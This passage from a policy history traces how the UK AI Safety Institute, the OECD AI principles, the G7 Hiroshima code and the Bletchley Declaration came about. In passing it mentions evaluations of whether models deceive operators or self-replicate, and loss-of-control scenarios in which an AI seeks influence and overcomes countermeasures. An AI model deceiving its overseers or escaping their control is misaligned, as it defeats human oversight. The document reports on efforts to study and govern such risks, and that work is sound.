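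The taskforce relied on partners to make up for its small size. In September it named four, including ARC Evals, and said it would also work with Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and with Jeff Alstott's team at RAND. By the end of October it had eleven partners. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, sat on the taskforce's advisory board with the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Marc Warner, head of the AI company Faculty, had helped the AI Council prepare its April briefing, and Faculty also became a partner. These connections support the view that personal access mattered, but very few people had tested a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, so any government would have called on some of the same people.

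Baroness Harding, a member of the Lords committee, objected that the advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and that Hogarth seemed to be building a team from a single discipline. Hogarth replied that he was eleven weeks into the job and had learned from start-ups that "if you try to do everything at once, you tend to do nothing". He said he would add more members.

The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the new body three functions: evaluating advanced AI, researching safety, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. The institute could hire staff, publish its work and use a new national supercomputer. It could also draw on secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that private testers lack. The government promised to keep annual funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level until the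 end of the decade, provided the institute still needed it.

The institute was "not a regulator". It could not forbid a release or make a company hand over a model, and it would not declare any system safe. Leading companies had promised the taskforce priority access to their models in June, but the government wrote only that it would seek the same for the institute.

### A proposal that governments measure AI themselves

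Two years earlier, Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic had made the case for a government team that measures AI in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They argued that AI kept surprising governments because officials relied on occasional meetings with experts. They wanted governments to treat AI more like inflation, which officials measure regularly because so many decisions depend on it.

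Many of the systems they wanted governments to measure were already on the market. They took as their example a NIST study that had tested more than a hundred face-recognition programs and found that accuracy varied considerably between demographic groups. They suggested that a government could run such tests continuously and rank products by fairness so that companies would compete to improve. It could also follow research by counting papers, tracking scores on standard tests and estimating the compute used for new results. If papers on AI for cyberattacks suddenly multiplied, for example, a government could put more money into cyber defence.

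They wanted the core of this work done inside government, partly because officials would be more likely to use the results and partly because the state would gain skilled staff. They predicted that without it, companies would pay for measurements that suited themselves and legislators would act in a hurry. They also warned that the plan could fail if a government set up a "measurement body" with little connection to decision-makers, so they proposed starting with small pilot projects for departments that had a definite need.

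| | Whittlestone and Clark, 2021 | The institute's founding paper, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Early warning, so that governments are caught off guard less often | To "minimise surprise" from rapid advances |
| What to test | AI of all kinds, mostly products on sale | The most advanced models, and narrower systems that could do great harm |
| Harms in view | Mainly bias, unreliability and threats to security | Misuse, harm to society, weak safeguards, loss of control |
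| Access | What an ordinary customer gets | Special access, if the company agrees |
| Staff | A core in government, with some work contracted out | The same |
| Link to regulation | Check whether products comply | Inform policy, with no role in compliance |

The institute's aim and staffing closely match Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 proposal, but its access does not, since they had deliberately ruled out privileged access to companies' internal systems. The founding paper also includes tests they had not proposed, of whether a model could deceive its operators or copy itself. Those tests, and the practice of running them before release, resemble ARC's work on GPT-4 and Shevlane and colleagues' framework much more closely. The institute combined the 2021 argument for measurement by the state with tests of a kind that private groups had since developed.

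Whittlestone and Clark feared that industry would "mark their own work", and Hogarth often warned against letting AI companies mark their own homework. The similarity is weak evidence of influence, because British people use the expression about nearly every industry.

The evidence that people near the government knew of the proposal is stronger. Whittlestone and Clark thanked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, for feedback on drafts of the paper, and Clifford interviewed them about it on his podcast in 2021. By April 2023, when the government asked him to advise on developing the taskforce until it had a chair, he had known the argument in detail for almost two years. He later helped to organise the summit and became vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board.

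That shows the idea could have reached the government through Clifford, but not that it did. The government had announced the taskforce before it publicly gave him this role, and when he started, the plan was still mainly to build and adopt AI. The shift towards testing came while he was advising, which is consistent with his having passed on the idea, but the companies' own warnings that May could also explain it. The paper was also circulating in other ways. That July, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, drew on it heavily in *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023). The report concluded that the government still lacked the means to monitor AI, and suggested that it ask leading developers to report when they began large training runs.

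Officials had a good published argument for building a team, but much of the practical design was missing. The AI Security Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* says there had been "no playbook" for such a body. Officials worked out what the team should do after they had started hiring, which counts somewhat against the view that preparation decided what governments adopted.

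### The Vaccine Taskforce as a model

Ministers said in both the April and June announcements that the new body was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, which the government had set up in 2020 to find and buy Covid vaccines. Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor, had led that taskforce and reported directly to the prime minister. She ordered several vaccines before anyone knew which would work, and Britain began vaccinating the public that December.

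Hogarth's taskforce copied the practice of appointing an outside chair from the investment world who reported directly to the prime minister, though Hogarth also reported to the technology secretary. The June announcement promised the "same agility and delegated authority". The taskforce did move quickly. Its director, Ollie Ilott, came from the prime minister's office and had run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. But the taskforce's authority was limited, because the department's most senior civil servant still answered for the spending and the usual Treasury controls applied.

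The comparison with the Vaccine Taskforce suited the plan of April 2023 better than the one that replaced it. Bingham could bargain with vaccine makers because they wanted the government's orders. Hogarth's taskforce would have been in a similar position had it remained a buyer of AI for public services. Once its main work was testing, it needed companies to give it access to valuable unreleased products and had much less to offer in return. Ministers still kept the model of a purchasing team, which had no obvious need for legal powers.

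### Why the government was ready to listen

British officials were already considering catastrophic risk from AI in 2021. That June, *Future Proof*, a report on extreme risks from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, urged the government to track progress in AI and recruit more technical experts. Angus Mercer, who co-wrote the report, was among those Whittlestone and Clark thanked. In September 2021, the government said in its National AI Strategy that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks but with different aims. The strategy also told officials to assess such risks and the government's own expertise.

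Those passages made it easier for a minister to raise the subject in 2023 without sounding eccentric, but they probably did little more. Neither document proposed a state testing body, and the March 2023 taskforce announcement did not take up the extreme risks both had discussed.

The published proposal closest to the AI Safety Institute came from the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague. In February 2023 the Tony Blair Institute published their call to reorganise the state around science and technology. Their plan for AI, *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023), followed on 13 June. It proposed a national laboratory called Sentinel that would research and test AI, and would in time become the "brain" of a British and an international regulator. Blair and Hague thought the experts ministers usually consulted had missed the importance of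 large language models until ChatGPT was in the news, so they wanted the government to abolish the AI Council and have the taskforce report directly to the prime minister.

The plan came too late to have inspired the taskforce, which already reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. It appeared five days before the government announced Hogarth's appointment, when ministers had presumably already chosen him. It could still have influenced the institute, which appeared less than five months after the plan and did much of what Sentinel was meant to do. Unlike Sentinel, the institute was not meant to serve a regulator, since Britain had no AI regulator. The AI Council no longer existed by September, when Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor and former member, referred to it in the past tense.

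Lawrence warned the Lords committee that a central team of specialists can absorb new technology quickly but struggles to spread that knowledge through the rest of an organisation. Whittlestone and Clark had foreseen much the same failure.

### Testing without legal powers

In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that the British approach was failing to provide assurance that AI was safe. It cited reports that most of the leading companies had not given the AI Safety Institute their newest models before release. Even when they did, testers could usually only send prompts and read the replies, without seeing the training data. A company could also change a model after the test, so that the public got a different version from the one tested.

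The critics noted that a drug company has to meet a regulator's standard before it can sell a medicine, whereas the institute could find a serious danger and be unable to stop the release. They wanted Parliament to let the institute demand models, training data and documents, and to let it and other regulators block products that seemed too unsafe. They estimated that established safety regulators typically cost over £100 million a year to run, and suggested that the industry might have to pay part of the cost.

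The government had answered some of this in advance. In the institute's founding paper, it accepted that tests could not prove a system safe, and presented them as an early warning that would help companies and governments make better decisions. That is a reasonable account of what the tests could do in 2023, but it depends on companies acting on the warning.

Another argument against a veto comes from the critics' own findings. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed dozens of specialists and concluded that tests on a model reveal little about the safety of products built with it. If so, an official with a veto would often have blocked the wrong thing or approved a dangerous one. The critics answered that medicines regulators got good tests because they had the power to refuse approval, so the power had to come first. This is plausible for drugs, where a trial can measure a known benefit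 and a known harm, but harder to apply to a general-purpose model. The critics' case for a power to demand access is much stronger, because using that power doesn't require anyone to know in advance what counts as a pass.

Voluntary access to models improved. By early 2024 the institute had begun testing models before release, according to the AI Security Institute's *Third progress report*. In autumn 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The UK institute keeps some methods confidential so that developers cannot prepare their models for the test, according to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*.

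Legal powers have been slower to arrive. The Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies that make the most powerful models. More than a year later, ministers were still preparing to consult on a bill, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025), and the Ada Lovelace Institute was still asking what powers of intervention regulators would have.

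### Copies abroad, and three changes of name

In London on 1 November 2023, the day before the British launch, Vice President Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department put it inside NIST, the agency whose face-recognition tests Whittlestone and Clark had admired. Christiano, who had advised the British taskforce, became the US institute's head of AI safety the following April. Japan, Singapore, Canada and others also set up institutes. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of a report on the British, American and Japanese institutes, all three were technical, had a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and lacked regulatory powers. The report also found that the British process leading up to Bletchley had strongly influenced them.

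This design was easy to copy because a minister could set up such a body without legislation. In that respect, the institutes support the view that legal authority determined which measures got through in 2023. Because no statute fixed the purpose of the British or the American institute, new ministers could also easily redirect either one.

On 14 February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Bias had been one of the priorities in the institute's founding paper and the leading example in Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 proposal, so the change took the institute further from what they had proposed.

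The American institute became CAISI that June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI became the industry's main point of contact in government for voluntary testing. It kept its existing tests and began assessing foreign systems, starting with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Governments also agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to form an international network of the institutes. It first met in San Francisco that November, with nine countries and the European Union as members. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from its name as well, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Most members' institutes still cannot compel a company to do anything. The European Union's AI Office is the main exception, because the AI Act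 gave it powers over general-purpose models.

The AI Security Institute has continued to work on a broad range of topics in 2026. In May it published research on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, and signed an agreement with its Australian counterpart to share findings and testing methods. In June it released a test, in speech and text across five languages, of whether AI systems admit to being AI when a user asks. This work is closer to the social questions of the 2021 proposal than one might expect from the word "security" in the institute's name. The same month, the institute published more of its evaluation software, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on cooperating to understand and manage the risks of advanced AI.

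## The OECD AI Principles and the G7 Hiroshima Process

The G7 governments agreed on the text of the Hiroshima Process in a little over five months in 2023. They had already agreed on general principles in 2019, at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and they took most of the detail from the promises that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023.

### How the OECD wrote its principles

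The OECD had been holding events on AI since 2016, and in May 2018 its digital policy committee decided to form an expert group. More than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society joined the group, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, according to the background notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The committee approved a draft in March 2019, and ministers adopted it on 22 May. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Forty-two countries backed it at the start, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). By July 2021, 46 governments did, according to White & Case's *AI Watch*.

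The recommendation has five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI:

1. AI should benefit people and the planet.
2. It should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
3. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system and be able to understand and challenge its results.
4. Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives.
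5. The people and organisations behind a system are accountable for its working properly.

The OECD Principles also recommend that governments do five things: invest in research, support shared resources such as data and computing, adapt their rules so that developers can try out and introduce trustworthy systems, prepare workers for change, and cooperate with other countries. All of this is very general, and none of it specifies which tests a developer should run on a new model.

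In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its text, G20 leaders met in Osaka and welcomed the G20 AI Principles, which were drawn from it. The G20 includes China and Russia, which do not belong to the OECD. They probably agreed largely because the principles required so little.

OECD decisions legally bind every member that does not abstain, but recommendations are not legally binding. The OECD describes a recommendation as a "political commitment" that governments are expected to do their best to carry out. A government that does nothing faces no penalty. The only firm deadline applied to the OECD's own committee, which had to report after five years on how governments were using the principles.

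That report led the OECD to revise its AI Principles in May 2024. The new text deals with misinformation and deliberate misuse, and says that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. It also lists intellectual property among the rights at risk, as the G7 had done the previous October, so by then the OECD and the G7 were influencing each other.

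### From Hiroshima to the code of conduct

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023. At the end of April, the group's digital ministers said they planned talks on generative AI, covering governance, copyright, transparency and disinformation (Carrier Management, 2023). Three weeks later, at the Hiroshima summit, G7 leaders told ministers to set up a working group with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, another intergovernmental body, and to hold the talks by the end of the year. The leaders' list of topics, quoted in Manila Bulletin's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative AI*, is almost identical to the ministers' list. Officials had therefore settled on the subject before Altman's Senate testimony in the week of the summit. The leaders' list did not mention weapons or loss of control.

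Over the summer the OECD sent the G7 members a questionnaire about generative AI. The results, published as the OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), were meant to help the governments find common priorities. According to the ministers' statement of 7 September (G7, 2023), the governments' main concerns included transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety. They hoped generative AI would raise productivity, improve healthcare and help with the climate crisis.

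The G7's September statement contained ten draft principles for developers of advanced AI and a promise to keep working on copyright and data protection. On 30 October the leaders announced eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct, as the National Law Review's *G7 Leaders Agree on Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct* (2023) reported. The eleventh principle, on data and copyright, was new. The code uses the principles as headings and explains what each involves. On 1 December ministers endorsed a wider package that extended the principles to everyone who supplies or uses AI.

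### Where the eleven actions came from

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is supposed to "build on" the OECD principles. The table compares it with the 2019 version of those principles and the White House commitments of July 2023.

| | Action in the code | OECD principles | White House commitments | New in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
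| 1 | Find and reduce risks before and after release | In general terms | Yes, with a list of harms to test for | Tests at several stages; models that train other models |
| 2 | Deal with flaws and misuse after release | In general terms | In part: rewards for reporting flaws | Monitoring for incidents and misuse |
| 3 | Publish capabilities, limits and suitable uses | In general terms | Yes | Risks to human rights |
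| 4 | Share information and report incidents | As advice to governments | Yes, except incidents | Reporting of incidents |
| 5 | Adopt and publish risk policies | Risk management only | No | Publication |
| 6 | Secure the models, including against insiders | In general terms | Yes | Physical security |
| 7 | Mark AI-generated content | No | Yes | Little |
| 8 | Put research on risks first | As advice to governments | Yes | Environmental harm |
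| 9 | Build AI for the world's greatest challenges | In general terms | Yes | Little |
| 10 | Help develop technical standards | As advice to governments | In part | A separate duty for developers |
| 11 | Manage training data, protect privacy and copyright | Privacy only | Privacy only | Copyright |

Eight of the eleven actions (1 to 4 and 6 to 9) correspond to the eight White House promises. Actions 5 and 10 are closer to the OECD text, and the copyright part of action 11 came from the G7's own list of topics.

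The drafters of the code almost certainly worked from the July document. Both texts add that hacking abilities could have "useful defensive applications and might be appropriate to include in a system". On weapons, the code repeats a phrase about lower barriers to "development, design, acquisition, or use" but drops the comma after "design", which looks like a copying error. The code mostly "calls on" organisations to act, but in a few places it has them "commit" to things, a verb that suits a list of promises by companies much better than a text issued by governments.

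In its July document, the White House promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". Inflection AI, one of the companies that had made the July promises, welcomed the code in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* for building on those promises and applying them outside the United States.

The drafters also used the OECD text. Under action 1, developers should be able to trace "datasets, processes, and decisions", which the OECD's text on traceability lists in the same order. But the OECD mainly contributed the general framework of trustworthy AI, human rights, and attention to risk at every stage of a system's life. The list of catastrophic harms, including self-replication, came from the White House, while the G7 leaders' own officials had been asking about copyright.

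The code is stricter than the July commitments in some ways. Unlike them, it covers models already on sale. It also declares some conduct unacceptable, including developing or deploying AI in ways that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". However, it sets no threshold for "substantial" and makes nobody responsible for deciding whether a company's conduct poses such risks.

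### Why it took only five months

The OECD principles had taken a year, although they are shorter and much vaguer than the code. The G7 could work faster partly because it is small and partly because it had a chair, a calendar of meetings and a secretariat at the OECD to do the paperwork. All seven members had already accepted the OECD principles, so they did not have to argue again about whether to mention human rights or economic growth.

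The governments also avoided deciding whether AI rules should be binding, the question most likely to divide them. The European Union was negotiating an AI law, while the United States was relying on voluntary promises. The code lets each jurisdiction apply the actions in its own way, so neither had to change its approach.

This partly supports the view that preparation decided what governments adopted. The OECD text was ready four years earlier, but on its own it would have led to another set of general principles. The specific parts of the code were only three months old when the leaders adopted it, and they were easy to adopt because leading AI companies had already agreed to them. The code also did not need a statute, so the limits of legal authority did not affect its adoption.

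### Reporting without checking

The code's main weakness was that no government or institution was responsible for checking whether companies followed it. The G7 promised only to "develop proposals" for monitoring. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the members asked the OECD to design a monitoring system, as the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) recounts. That summer, the OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in 10 countries, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The OECD launched the final version on 7 February 2025.

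An organisation that takes part answers 39 questions about how it manages risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires the organisation to attest that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge. The OECD does not check them, and warns readers that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

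The first round produced 25 reports, including ones from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, nine Japanese companies and a private school in South Korea. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, a summary of the first 19, found that companies increasingly use AI to test other AI systems. Firms that sell to the public often publish details of their models, while those that sell to other businesses tend to tell only their customers. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’*, noted that companies often cited European legislation as an influence on their practices. A binding law may therefore explain some of the conduct they report under the voluntary code.

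The most thorough assessment is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 24 of the reports and a survey of 110 people in the field. Most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Thirteen reports covered the whole company, one mainly covered particular models, and ten mixed the two, so readers could seldom compare developers. These problems arose partly because many questions asked only whether an organisation did something. The length of a report did not reflect the company's importance. The paper lists Microsoft's report at 60 pages, the school's at 14 and Anthropic's at 10.

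Defenders of the framework can point out that writing a report makes departments within a company agree on who is responsible for what, and that some participants found gaps that way. Bogen and colleagues accepted this and wanted to keep the framework, but with reports that included more numbers and stated clearly which parts an outsider had audited. Companies may resist being compared. Researchers at the University of Tokyo, who interviewed 11 participants, met objections when they proposed ranking or scoring the reports.

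Version 2.0, which the OECD launched on 28 May 2026, mostly took a different approach, with simpler questions, separate ones for developers and for businesses that only use AI, and new material on AI agents. The aim was to attract smaller firms, according to OECD (2026). At the time, OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report, but by the end of November fewer than half had done so. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were among those that had not.

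By then the OECD had published 35 reports for 2026, ten of them from France, where no organisation had reported in the first round. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, which suggests that organisations report when their own government encourages them to. The new participants include the operator of the Paris metro, whose suppliers may find its report useful. But the G7 wrote the code for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", and two of those developers, Meta and xAI, have not reported in either round. Chinese developers can't report, because only organisations from countries that belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that have adopted the OECD principles, are eligible, and China's support for the G20 version does not count as adoption.

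Governments have joined more readily than developers. By January 2026, a "Friends Group" of 57 countries and one region had endorsed the aims of the Hiroshima Process, though endorsing them required little.

### What passed into binding law

Some of this wording entered EU law through Recital 110 of the AI Act, which explains what "systemic risk" from general-purpose models means. The recital repeats the code's list of harms almost word for word, including models that copy themselves and a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city". A recital imposes no duties, but courts and officials use it to interpret the articles that do. The item on self-replication thus went from a small charity's tests to a European law in less than a year and a half, probably by way of the companies' promises.

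The OECD's definition of an AI system has spread further. The 2019 version defined it as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing "real or virtual environments". Congress copied this nearly verbatim into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and Biden's executive order of October 2023 took its definition of AI from that act.

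Nine days after the order, the OECD revised its definition of an AI system. It added "content" to the outputs, to cover generative AI, and allowed for implicit objectives. It also replaced "real" with "physical". The EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI and California's SB 53 all refer to "physical or virtual environments", which shows that they drew on the revised version. In its notes, the OECD says that officials had identified "a window of opportunity" for the change. European negotiators were then settling the final text of the AI Act, and reached a political agreement a month later.

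## The Bletchley Declaration and the international scientific report

China had no part in the G7 texts of 30 October 2023. Two days later it signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with the European Union and 27 other countries, including the United States, India and Saudi Arabia. The declaration creates no legal duties. It matters mainly because governments in dispute over chips and technology agreed on one description of the risks of advanced AI.

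### What the signatories agreed to

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) sets out the governments' two-part agenda. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks from frontier AI and keep it up to date. Each would also develop its own policies to deal with those risks, including safety tests and public-sector expertise, and collaborate with the others "as appropriate". The governments promised to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. They also agreed that developers of unusually powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, and encouraged those developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

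The Bletchley Declaration does not commit its signatories to stop or delay anything. It sets no compute threshold, requires no tests and provides no way to check what signatories do. It also omits military AI, although some participants raised it.

Participants discussed bolder ideas but left them for later summits, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). One was to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law, and another was to presume that some models are dangerous until proven safe. Participants also suggested that governments test models early in training, limit how often a system may fail, and require an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure.

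### Where the wording came from

The declaration's best-known sentence refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. People worried about AI had written in similar terms for years. In January 2017, researchers and others at a Future of Life Institute conference in Asilomar, California, drew up 23 principles for AI, one of which called for planning against catastrophic or existential risks. The table compares the declaration with those principles and three texts from 2023.

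| | Worst outcome | Misuse or accident? | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles, January 2017 | "Catastrophic or existential risks" | Not distinguished | People should choose whether to delegate decisions to AI |
| Statement on extinction, May 2023 | Extinction | Not distinguished | Not mentioned |
| *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | Severe harm to public safety, possibly worldwide | "Intentional misuse or accident" | Models might evade it through deception |
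| British discussion paper, October 2023 | Permanent and catastrophic loss of control | Both | People might hand it over, or AI systems might take it |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Catastrophic" harm | "Deliberate or unintentional" | "Unintended issues of control" |

The declaration most closely resembles *Frontier AI Regulation*. Both discuss misuse alongside accidents, single out biology, cyberattacks and disinformation, and give the same reason for concern, that nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Writing on safety often pairs misuse with accidents, so that similarity is only moderate evidence that the drafters used the paper.

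The declaration is milder than what the British government had been publishing. On 26 October, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, quoted the statement on extinction in full, though he added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. The declaration mentions neither extinction nor existential risk, and it omits the phrase "loss of control", which the government had used to define the summit's subject.

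*Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, explained what it meant by the phrase. People might hand more and more important decisions to AI systems because the systems were cheaper or better at them, until taking the decisions back became too difficult. Or an AI system might seek influence, which would require both a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to overcome countermeasures. The paper found early signs of some relevant abilities, such as manipulation, but concluded that no existing system could survive and replicate on its own. It repeatedly noted that experts disagreed on these questions. Its reviewers included Paul Christiano and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about claims for AI.

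### How "frontier AI" became the government's term

*Frontier AI* (2023), a post on Making Science Public, a blog about the language of science, found the first uses of the term "frontier AI" in news and academic databases around 2018, several of them Chinese. In March that year, for example, China Daily reported a minister's plan to train experts to work on "frontier AI-related science issues", where "frontier" simply meant advanced.

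The term "frontier" became associated with danger in July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. On 26 July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and instead defined frontier models as those that exceeded the most advanced existing models and could perform a wide variety of tasks.

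When the British government renamed its taskforce in September, it used a definition that matches, word for word, one from a July blog post by three of the paper's authors. Borrowing is the only likely explanation. By October, the government had adopted a new definition covering "highly capable" general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. This appears to combine the paper's opening with the Forum's comparison. The government was more open about its borrowing than most adopters. Its introduction to the summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), acknowledges that it built on definitions from civil society and companies.

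Adding "match" brought existing models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, under the British definition. In July, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute had called "frontier model" a moving target that excluded existing models from regulation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported. The government also included narrow AI systems with dangerous abilities, such as tools for biological design, which *Frontier AI Regulation* had deliberately left to more targeted laws.

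Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, complained that October that OpenAI had coined the term. It hadn't, but it had helped give the term its new meaning. Four of the paper's 24 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and the company had co-founded the Forum. An online forum post, *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, described "frontier" as having pleasant associations with discovery and warned that people who used it might seem friendlier to industry than they were.

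### Getting China to sign

On 24 May 2023, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. TIME's *Ground zero for AI safety*, citing two people who knew about the meeting, reports that the executives expected to talk about economic opportunities. Instead, according to the article, Sunak asked about the risks and why they had signed the statement on extinction, and invited them to a summit. The statement did not appear until 30 May, so either Sunak had seen it early or someone later confused two events. The Government Office for Science had already been consulting experts on the future risks of frontier AI since April.

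Henry de Zoete, the prime minister's adviser on AI, led the British approach to the summit, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. In early September two representatives, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, began talks with other countries and the leading companies. The government had chosen a narrow subject, misuse and loss of control, and planned for only about 100 participants. These limits probably made agreement easier, since a text on surveillance or free speech would have quickly divided the invited countries.

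Clifford gave the fullest first-hand account in an early 2024 interview, ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*. He said the government decided early on that an international discussion of AI governance would not be credible unless China was at least invited, although some in Sunak's party disliked the idea. Clifford and others went to Beijing and found themselves "pushing on an open door". The Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, gave them a presentation that covered weapons and autonomous replication, much as a post on the Effective Altruism Forum might have. He did not know how much the Chinese researchers had taken these categories from Western writing. China was keen to send academics and companies as well as officials.

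British officials planned for two levels of agreement at the summit, one global and one among Western countries and their partners. Clifford expected the global agreement to be "thin", and it became the declaration. The other went further and included an agreement to test models before release. China did not join the testing agreement, so it agreed to a description of the risks and to more research and discussion, but to nothing that gave another government access to a Chinese company's models.

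Clifford thought the timing had been lucky. In late 2023, American export controls on chips seemed to be working and China felt behind, so it had a reason to talk. He doubted that a summit in May 2024 would have achieved even the declaration's thin agreement. This opportunity was separate from the public alarm over ChatGPT, and nobody in London had created it. Clifford had an interest in presenting the declaration as something that almost didn't happen, but the next summit supports his account. China attended the Seoul meeting in May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement, although that statement also asked for more than the declaration had.

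The British government has not published drafts of the declaration or a record of what each delegation asked for, and no Chinese negotiator has given an account like Clifford's. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether "loss of control" was ever in a draft or, if it was, who removed it.

### Distant risks and powerful companies

Many critics thought the summit focused on the wrong risks. Stilgoe called the risks under discussion "mostly imaginary" and said the government had let the AI industry set the agenda. The roboticist Noel Sharkey had long argued that there was no evidence of an existential threat and that biased systems were already doing harm in policing and hiring. Computer Weekly reported that speakers at a Royal Society event a week before the summit also complained about the emphasis on existential risk.

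In response, the government accepted that bias, misinformation and job losses were serious, but argued that the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7 and national governments were already working on them. The new summit would cover the risks that no existing forum covered. This was a fair account of the international bodies but a weaker one of Britain, where the domestic work consisted mainly of a white paper and no AI bill was before Parliament. The declaration goes further than the government's original scope in one paragraph, which lists fairness, privacy, bias and human rights and calls all of them "critically important", though the agenda for action that follows covers only frontier AI.

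The complaint about companies is harder to dismiss. An academic quoted by the University of Oxford thought that agreeing that AI was risky was no progress, and that technology executives should have been kept in the background because they had a conflict of interest. After the summit, Sunak interviewed Elon Musk on stage. Yet the companies did not sign the declaration, and it contains little that they would have wanted. Their influence is clearer in the definition of "frontier" and in the testing agreement, which let them decide what access to give.

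Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, defended the summit but conceded that both its agreements lacked detail (Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*). Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, attended the first day. The Centre considered it a significant achievement to have American and Chinese officials on one stage discussing shared problems.

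### A climate panel for AI

The summit also commissioned a scientific report, based on an idea much older than the declaration. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. Volunteer scientists review the published evidence, and the IPCC does no research of its own. Governments approve the summary line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for them to reject the findings later.

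President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed an equivalent of the IPCC for AI in March 2018, as the United Nations University's *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence* recounts. That June, in the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the two countries called for an international study group that would become a global point of reference for research on AI. In December they announced a mandate for an International Panel on AI. The mandate was already broader than the IPCC's, because the panel would also convene international AI initiatives, according to the Prime Minister of Canada.

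The United States objected that such a body might hold back its companies. By August 2019, the proposal had become the Global Partnership on AI, according to the timeline in the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. The partnership started work in June 2020, with the United States as a member. Its stated aim was to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI policy", according to Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*. It ran working groups and projects, but was not required to tell governments regularly what AI could do. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, co-chaired its group on responsible AI.

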